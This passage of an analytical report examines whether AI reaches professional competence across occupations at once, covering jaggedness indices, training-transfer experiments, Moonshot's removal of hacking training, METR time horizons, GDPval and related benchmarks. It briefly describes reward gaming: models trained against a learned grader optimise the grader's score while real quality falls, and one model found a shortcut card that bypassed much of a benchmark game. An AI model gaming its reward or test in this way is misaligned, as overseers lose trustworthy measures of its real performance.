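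The correlations give some support to the claim that mastering one profession is a signal of broader ability. If an AI model masters one profession, it is likely also better than its predecessors at other work. If a model mastered law, for example, a law firm's accountants would have reason to test it on accounting. But it could improve on earlier models and still fall far below what an employer would accept.

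### Measuring unevenness against people

Google DeepMind's proposed jaggedness index adds the missing human baseline. For each task, Morris and colleagues subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They then clip the result, for example to between −3 and 3, so that one vastly superhuman score can't dominate the index. The index, J, is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all tasks. A model with the same clipped score on every task would have an index of zero, whether that score was above or below the human average.

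They illustrate the calculation with two tests, the AIME mathematics competition, which has 15 questions, and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | Standard deviations from human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |
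| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tests, the index is half the difference between the results. It is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. On these tests the newer model is better and more even, mainly because its visual reasoning result improved much more than its other result.

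Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and it doesn't establish whether AI is becoming less jagged. With a different pair of tests, the index could easily have risen. These two tests also have low ceilings. A perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1. Any model with perfect scores on both would have an index of about 0.47, however uneven its other abilities were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the top in mathematics, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in the puzzles, and improvement there was bound to lower the index.

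Even with hundreds of well-chosen tasks, a single figure would not show whether a model is strong on most tasks or only a few, which is what matters most for the professions. Suppose a model is two standard deviations above the professional average on nine tasks and two below it on the tenth. Its index is 1.2. A model with the opposite profile, strong on one task and weak on nine, also has an index of 1.2. The first could do most of a professional's work, while the second is closer to a chess computer, which does one narrow task well. To tell them apart, researchers need each model's results on every task, measured against working professionals.

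## Training experiments on whether skill carries over between fields

Benchmark scores can show that models good at mathematics are usually good at law too, but not whether training in mathematics improves performance in law. To find out, researchers can train identical copies of a model on different subjects and give them all the same tests. If a copy trained further only in mathematics also gets better at law, the training must have caused the improvement, because nothing else changed.

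### Practising only mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 published models trained to reason. In most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. But the models differed in size, data and training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They trained one copy on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

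| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
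| Common sense about time | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation improved mathematics performance by similar amounts. Reinforcement learning also raised the score on every other test, while imitation lowered it on six of the eight. So whether skill carries over depends on how the model learned it as well as on how closely the fields are related.

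The amount that carried over is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues measure it with a transferability index:

index = 100 × average relative gain in other tests / average relative gain in mathematics.

For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the index was about 80 on the other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and healthcare) and 29 on the remaining four. But relative gains give a lot of weight to tests where the model started badly. Going from 10% to 28.2% on conversational questions counts as a gain of 182%. That one test accounts for nearly nine-tenths of its group's result, and the planning test does the same in the other group. A model fresh from pretraining often fails because it doesn't answer in the required format, so some of these gains may show only that it had learned the format. On healthcare questions, the closest of these tests to a professional exam,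 the model improved by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation because the model practises on its own attempts instead of copying another model's writing, and so changes less. They measured how far each kind of training shifted the model's internal activity. On mathematics problems, the shift was 8.5 on their scale after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because on tests that need little reasoning the shifts were nearly equal (36.9 and 38.2), while the model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 53% and the one trained by imitation 21%.

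### Six kinds of reasoning

Training on mathematics might improve other skills unusually well or unusually badly. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared mathematics with five other fields: programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out what a program will do without running it. For each field, they trained separate copies of two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems. They trained another copy of each model on all 18,000 problems.

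The model got better at mathematics, programming and science when it practised other fields. It improved much less at logic, simulation and table tasks this way, and made large gains in them only when it practised them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining data contain a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning helps the model use what it has already learned about them. On this explanation, practice in other fields helps less with logic, simulation and table tasks because the model learned little about them in pretraining.

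Cheng and colleagues compared the model they trained on all six fields with other developers' models. One of these was Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that started from the same Qwen model but whose developers had concentrated on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% on a competition mathematics test, while the broadly trained model scored 34.9%. But on logic puzzles that involve working out who lives in which house, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the broadly trained model scored 45.2%. These puzzles look easy beside competition mathematics, and most people would expect anyone good at the mathematics to manage them.

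Difficulty also affected how much skill carried over. Within mathematics and programming, practice in other fields helped more on easy tests than on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained only on harder mathematics problems scored higher on the competition test than one trained on problems of mixed difficulty (21.7% against 15.8%), but lower on a basic programming test (73.1% against 82.3%). Training a model towards expert level in one field may therefore help it less in other fields than training it on easier material.

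This counts fairly strongly against the joint-arrival claim, since expert work is among the hardest in any field. But the copy that practised all six fields did about as well in each as the copies that had specialised in it, and sometimes better. One model can apparently learn several fields without much interference, at least when there are only six. Developers who pay for training data in many professions could therefore improve a model in all of them at once, even if practice in one didn't help with the others.

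If Cheng and colleagues are right about pretraining, the parts of a profession that people write down should benefit most from training in other fields. In law, these would include reading contracts and constructing arguments. Running a case for a year leaves much less of a written record, so it would probably need its own training.

Both experiments used Qwen models that were small by the standards of 2026. Cheng and colleagues note that other researchers had improved Qwen's mathematics by giving rewards at random, and that this worked much less well on other families of models. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so some of what looks like transfer may come from practice of any kind.

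Later work on a much larger model did find transfer between different kinds of material. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot reports that reinforcement learning on image tasks also improved the model's scores on two text-only tests of knowledge and reasoning. In an earlier stage of training, text examples alone prepared the model for visual tasks better than a mixture that included human-designed visual examples. Moonshot thinks this worked because pretraining had already linked text and images in the model. That fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation, though the text-only tests are still exams with definite answers.

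### Taking hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot published something close to the opposite experiment, in which a developer removes training in one field and sees how much skill remains. It was about to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to limit the model's hacking ability to growing fears that AI could make hacking easier.

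According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the fullest account of this work, Moonshot noticed that its model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as training continued. It traced the rise to security material in the general data used at an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the versions with and without the security training on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software.

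*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version without that material solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The released version therefore kept about 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. That figure slightly overstates how much was kept, because scores near 100% have little room to rise, and the share of failed tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. On a log-odds scale, which allows for this, the released version kept about 73% of the improvement.

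A natural interpretation is that general ability made up for most of the missing material. A model that had become better at understanding large programs, using tools and persisting through long tasks could work out much of what that material would have taught it. If the same happened in the professions, a developer could leave out most training specific to auditing and still get a fairly good auditor.

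The result may have more ordinary explanations. Hacking is close to programming, and Moonshot kept the programming tasks, so the skill may have carried over only between closely related fields. Kimi K3.1 Pro also uses the same base model as Kimi K3, and Maier mentions no removal of security material from pretraining, so more reinforcement learning may have brought out knowledge the model already had. Filters also miss things, so some security material may have remained in the later stages of training.

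The low starting point also needs explaining. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. It raises the possibility that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) was the cause. If Kimi K3 was unusually weak for a model of its general ability, part of the rise from 33% to 81% would come from correcting that weakness and would be little evidence of how far general ability can replace specific training.

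The comparison between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is still good evidence that a model can do without much of the specialised material in one field if it keeps training in a neighbouring one. An experiment more relevant to the professions would remove law from the training material, keep accounting and programming, and then test the model on a lawyer's work.

### Learning from experience

All these experiments change a model's training before anyone uses it. Professionals also learn while they work, and a model that could do the same would depend much less on what its developer chose to teach it. It could start as a mediocre surveyor and become a good one without anyone buying surveying data. Professions that AI companies neglect might then become automatable soon after the ones they prioritize.

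Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of this ability based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, which is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. A model plays the same opening segment ten times, and each attempt would take an experienced person two to four hours. The first eight attempts are for learning. The model can reach up to 21 objectives, and its score is the better of its last two attempts. The record of play is too long for the model to keep in full, so it has to write notes to itself about what worked.

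Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes runs from that summer in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over as many as 30 attempts. They kept choosing similar decks of cards, even though a good deck can be worth twice as much as a bad one. They also charged at objectives and took needless damage. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they reached only two to three and a half more objectives, so poor note-taking wasn't their only problem. Newer models scored higher than older ones only because they started higher.

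GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on the work of one of the benchmark's creators. The model had found a card that let it bypass much of the game. The best human player in Epoch's study had used the same card, so the discovery was legitimate. Epoch still banned it because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick.

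A high score doesn't prove that a model learned from practice, so Epoch compares a model's score after ten attempts with its score when it gets only two and must do its best at once. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Most recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts, by almost as much as people do.

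The human comparison rests on only 13 people, and Epoch had to calculate their learning differently. It subtracted their score on the first two attempts, which they knew didn't count, so they may have learned a little less than the figures imply. An outside audit in July also concluded that the set-up might be limiting the models' performance.

It is less clear why models improved so fast. In July, Epoch AI interpreted their failure as a sign that they were still limited by what their training covered, and thought companies could probably fix it by training them on similar games. Companies may have since done so. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that within months, models went from barely beating another complicated card game to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting, though they won at most 20% of the time at its hardest. Alternatively, models may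 have become better at keeping notes in general, which would also help them with office work. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, when working on ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, invented a compact notation to record where things were and what it planned to do next.

Results also conflict in other tests of how well AI learns from experience. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports that the speed at which agents learn from a realistic working environment has doubled about every three months. By contrast, Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes an experiment in which 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Most of the students shifted from seeking immediate gains to thinking ahead. Four AI agents designed to improve themselves made only brief progress. They reflected on their mistakes but failed to turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

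Learning from one setting may also fail to help in another. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which models rewrote the software that agents use to play games. Their changes helped with the games they had practised on. On new games the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4, so the true effect could be zero.

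A lawyer's experience is also much harder to learn from than a board game. The game restarts in the same position each time and its rules never change, whereas a lawyer may see a particular kind of dispute twice a year, with different people in it, and never find out whether the advice was right. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the three models that now learn the game almost as well as people, yet it fell short in Hong's tests of everyday office work. Learning from ten rounds of practice with a clear score is probably a small part of learning a job.

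### Are mathematics and coding ahead because computers can check them?

Verifiable rewards are the usual explanation for why AI became so good at mathematics and programming before most other work. Joshua Gans told Metz that coding is "not representative of everything AI does", because it is much easier to tell what works in coding. A program can mark a million attempts overnight, compared with perhaps twenty for a senior lawyer.

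Cheng and colleagues found answers harder to grade outside mathematics and code. Correct answers to science questions can take many forms, so they used a small language model to judge whether each response matched the reference answer. Because both the grader and the data were less reliable, they filtered more strictly, and the final filter removed 89% of the remaining science questions, compared with 54% in mathematics. These questions at least had known answers, which much professional work lacks.

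A checkable score isn't enough to make models good at a task. Earthborne Rangers has one, and models were still bad at it in July. Logic puzzles have one too, and the mathematics specialists could hardly solve any. Developers also have to decide to train on a task, and they had other reasons to choose programming, such as its large market and their own work as programmers. Mathematics and code are also plentiful in pretraining data. No experiment has separated these causes, and verifiable rewards probably get somewhat more credit than they deserve.

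Models have also improved a lot through training without verifiable rewards. In 2022 OpenAI had people rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This kind of training, on top of pretraining, is much of the reason chatbots can write a tactful letter. Law professors also preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers, in a field where no program can mark the work.

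The weakness of the method is that the model learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Later in 2022, three OpenAI researchers showed that when a model is trained for long enough against a predicted ranking, its predicted quality keeps rising while its real quality starts to fall. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, so developers can train against it for far longer. That would explain why models are decent at almost everything people write about and extraordinary at tasks a computer can score.

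Recent models keep improving at work that is hard to grade, though unevenly. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on simulated projects that would last several weeks and involve thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra gained about 90 points on a chess-style rating, which means it should win about 63% of direct comparisons with its predecessor. Its analysis improved, but its presentation got worse. Analysis is usually easier to check than presentation, so one would expect this result if much of the improvement came from training with checkable rewards, although a single model's results could easily have another cause.

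If the main obstacle is a lack of good graders, the gap between programming and law depends on how quickly developers can make them. A model that applies lawyers' marking criteria should be able to grade a contract or a memo. It would be much worse at grading a decision to settle a case, because even the lawyers who wrote the criteria might disagree about the right answer.

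## Tests of single work tasks from many occupations

The training experiments mostly measured skill at exams and puzzles. Researchers have also tested AI on sample tasks from people's jobs, which shows more directly how much the professions differ.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes an influential early test of a single profession, a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). One task was to invent a product and plan its launch, in 18 steps. The other, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail, was a business problem that required comparing a spreadsheet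 with what people had said in interviews.

On the product task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced work about 40% higher in quality. On the business problem, GPT-4 made consultants less accurate. Without it, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this pattern a "jagged technology frontier". AI helps with some tasks and makes people worse at others that look about as hard, even within one workflow. Many of the consultants apparently accepted a wrong answer to a problem they could have solved themselves, so they didn't know that AI did badly on this task. This is a good reason not to infer too much from AI's success at one part of a profession. But the experiment can't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers deliberately designed one that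 AI would get wrong. Estimating their frequency would require sampling tasks without regard to how well AI is likely to do on them.

### 60,000 ratings by workers

The largest such test is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. It started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and kept the 11,768 where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do it. Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in up to 700 words.

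People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings, covering 6,648 tasks. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks.

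Across all 41 models, 60% of answers were usable without changes, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The pool includes some old and small models, so these figures understate what the best could do. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' share of usable answers rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

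The study's title refers to two ways in which AI might take over work. In a crashing wave, AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, and each new model moves the boundary. People whose tasks take a day would see AI go from useless to excellent within a short time. In a rising tide, AI is only slightly worse at long tasks than at short ones, and gradually improves at all of them. To tell which is happening, Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

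log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length),

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A more negative β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. They found a β of −0.27, so at a success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer costs about 6.6 percentage points. When they fitted the same curve to data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI mostly on software tasks, β was −1.08.

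The table shows the effect of this difference for two hypothetical models, an earlier one that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and a later one that succeeds on half of 100-hour tasks.

| Slope (β) | Model | 6-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | Earlier | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| −0.27 | Later | 69% | 63% | 57% |
| −1.08 | Earlier | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| −1.08 | Later | 96% | 90% | 75% |

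With the steep slope, a hundredfold increase in the length of tasks AI can handle takes it from failing most ten-hour tasks to completing most of them, while with the flat slope it raises the success rate by only 14 percentage points.

The length of task that leading models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This figure is easy to misread because the curve is so flat that each doubling in length corresponds to only about two percentage points of success. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

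Newer models also appear to have improved broadly. Leading models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on long tasks as on short ones. With a few exceptions, the improvement was also similar across groups of occupations. This is probably the best task-level evidence so far for the joint-arrival claim. Correlations between benchmark scores couldn't establish it, because they don't measure how fast each skill is improving.

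### Differences between occupations

The study also gives success rates for 22 groups of related occupations. The table lists most of the groups that contain demanding professions, along with repair work, which scored highest. The last column roughly converts the gaps into time, assuming that every group improves at the pace of the leading models in 2024 and 2025, about 0.36 a year in log-odds.

| Occupations | Usable answers | Average task length (hours) | Years behind healthcare practitioners |
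|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.5 ahead |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 | 0 |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 | 1.1 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| Science | 54.8% | 16.3 | 1.2 |
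| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 1.7 |

Gaps of a year or two would easily fit the joint-arrival claim. The legal figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from 600 ratings of about 120 examples, but the claim would still hold if law were another year behind.

The order of the table can be misleading, though. Repair work comes first because the study left out physical tasks, so its 69% covers work like writing up a fault, not fixing a boiler. Computing, which AI companies have worked on harder than almost anything else, scored lower than food preparation and serving (64.8%). The computing tasks were longer and perhaps more difficult, and programmers may have rated more strictly than cooks. A success rate in this study therefore depends on how demanding the written part of an occupation is and on who rated the output, so it doesn't measure how close AI is to doing the job.

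### METR's time horizons

METR measures difficulty by timing skilled people on each task. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and finds the task length at which a model's fitted success rate is 50%, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The term is confusing because it refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI can keep working.

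An AI model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, even among software tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

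By 2026 the leading models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

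The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

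METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applies METR's method to nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had time horizons of between 50 minutes and a little over three hours, and these were doubling every two to six months. In tests of operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

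If horizons double every four months, a model needs only a little over two years to cover a hundredfold gap, and METR itself estimated that computer use was about two years behind. By METR's measure, the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months, so driving fell further behind software each year. If law lags accounting the way computer use lags mathematics, the two professions will become automatable fairly close together, but if it lags the way driving does, the gap could grow to decades.

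Nobody knows which pattern most professions will follow, because METR's benchmarks mostly covered fields where AI is relatively strong. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills the benchmarks barely test. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

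The November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement, though all of them were relevant to AI research. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have been getting better at this design task, however. METR described newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

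Performance can also vary more within one job than between occupations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents completed, on average, 46% of its own research tasks that take people two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). That is a 54-point difference in success rates within one company's research work, compared with a range of 19 points across all the occupations in the MIT study.

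OpenAI's data also suggest that METR's horizons are far too long to describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half, which wouldn't change the long-run picture much. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If so, the two measures are following different trends and the delay will keep growing.

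### Why one curve is steep and the other flat

The simplest explanation for the difference between METR's and MIT's results, that software is unusual, doesn't work very well. In the MIT study, the slope for computing and mathematics was −0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together. METR also found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job barely predicted whether OpenAI's model o1 would succeed. Price should be a decent proxy for how long a job takes, and the METR researcher who wrote about this in January still didn't know why it predicted so little.

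Mertens and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference in slope. METR's data include tasks that take a person only seconds, which AI almost never gets wrong, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. People's estimates of how long a task takes are inaccurate, which would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Unreliable ratings would also flatten the curve, but around a 50% success rate, about three-quarters of them would have to be random to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27.

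Curvature in METR's data is another possible explanation, but it makes the puzzle harder to solve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that software tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from two minutes to 30, and then get steadily harder. Most of the MIT study's tasks take between half an hour and 25 hours, which is the range where METR's curve is steep.

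A better explanation is that long tasks differ in how many chances they give a model to ruin everything. Mertens and colleagues describe a model of this. Suppose that a task of length T contains

N = N₀ × T^γ

critical steps, and one fatal mistake at any of them spoils the result. The number of steps that an AI gets through before its first fatal mistake varies from attempt to attempt, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the success curve is then

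β = −γ/σ.

The curve is steep if longer tasks contain many more critical steps (a large γ), and flat if they don't. A program with one serious bug may not run, and a bigger program has more places for a bug, but a long report with one weak paragraph is usually still usable.

In METR's own data, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The longer videos were at least 15 times as long, but answering a question about one doesn't take 15 times as many steps. METR doesn't think time horizons mean much when task length and success are this weakly related. It leaves out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. In the MIT study's pooled data, the figure is about 1.08.

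The way the MIT study built its tasks probably matters too. The average task supposedly takes a person more than ten hours, yet 84% of the AI answers were under 600 words. Few people need ten hours to write that much, so most of the time would presumably go on gathering information. An HR manager reporting on why staff are leaving would spend days interviewing people and perhaps an hour writing the summary. GPT-5's example of this task would have to include the interview findings, because the study required each example to contain everything needed to answer it. The AI would then only have to write the summary, which is about as hard for a ten-hour task as for a two-hour one.

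If this is right, the flat curve is partly a result of the test's design. Long tasks would look harder for AI if it also had to do the interviews. The study's other main result, that newer models improve at a similar rate across occupations, is more reliable because every model worked under the same conditions.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) uses more substantial tasks and a tougher standard. It covers 44 well-paid knowledge occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. They include preparing legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts. Other experts in the occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

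The first results came out in September 2025. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in nearly every sector, and did best in retail, wholesale and government. OpenAI's models had gone from winning about 10% of comparisons to about 35% in a year. By December, judges considered GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's 70.9% of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this figure in detail. The best model later reached about 74%, also counting ties.

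These percentages are easy to confuse with the MIT study's. In the autumn of 2025, leading models were producing usable answers to more than 70% of the MIT tasks, while the best model in GDPval was still slightly behind the professionals. It is easier to produce usable work than to match an expert. But a model can also win a comparison with work that no client would accept, if the expert did badly too. And a model that ties or wins 71% of the time loses the other 29%. The percentage doesn't show whether the losing work was nearly as good or disastrous, which an employer would want to know.

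GDPval has too few tasks per occupation to reliably measure how much AI performance varies between occupations. Arora puts the total at 1,320, or 30 per occupation. If AI were exactly level with professionals in every occupation, chance alone could easily produce a score of 35% in one and 65% in another. OpenAI has published only 220 of the tasks, or five per occupation, so a single result in the published set moves an occupation's score by 20 points. Differences in a ranking of all 44 occupations by GDPval score would therefore be mostly noise. The results by sector are more reliable because they combine several occupations. AI was close to parity with professionals in most sectors in 2025, which suggests that its progress wasn't confined to a few of them.

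### What the tests leave out

None of these tests samples a whole job. The MIT study's filter removed 37% of O*NET's tasks before anyone tested a model. The filter relied on GPT-4's estimates of which tasks AI could help with, and some of those may have been wrong, but most of the removed tasks were presumably physical. If AI failed at all of them, a 70% success rate on the rest would come to about 44% of all tasks. The filter also removed more tasks from some occupations than from others. AI could get the same score on the remaining tasks of a surgeon and a tax accountant, even if those tasks were most of the accountant's job and a small part of the surgeon's. So the real differences between occupations are larger than those in the table.

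All three groups also gave the AI information that a worker would have to find. METR says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project could do in two hours. Transformer's account of GDPval makes a similar point, that AI did well on discrete, well-defined projects where the necessary context fits in the prompt. A lawyer's client doesn't arrive with a 150-word summary of everything relevant to the case. (The Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, and Epoch AI's workplace tests come closer to real conditions.)

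The tests are still informative, because writing things up from known facts is a large part of many professions, and models have become much better at it in nearly all of them at about the same time. On this kind of work the professions seem to be one or two years apart, much closer than the history of chess and translation would suggest. If finding the facts is a single skill that AI lacks everywhere, AI may master the professions late but at about the same time. But finding facts in a hospital means examining a patient, and finding them in a company's accounts means knowing which invoice to ask about. If those are different skills, the professions could end up much further apart than their scores on prepared tasks suggest.

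Small differences in success rates on tasks can also become large differences between jobs. If the recent trend continues, which Mertens and colleagues consider an optimistic assumption, leading models will produce usable answers to between 88% and 97% of the MIT study's tasks by 2030, depending on the length of the task. In a job of 20 independent tasks, a model would have an 8% chance of doing each task once without a failure if its success rate were 88% per task, and a 54% chance if it were 97%.

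## Tests of whole projects and everyday jobs

In most tests of single tasks, the AI is given the facts it needs and produces one piece of work. On a whole project, or in an ordinary week at an office, a worker also has to find out what the client or employer wants, move between several programs and deliver something they will accept. Researchers have started to test AI on this kind of work, and it does much worse than on single tasks.

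### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animated adverts, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and think a reasonable client would accept it.

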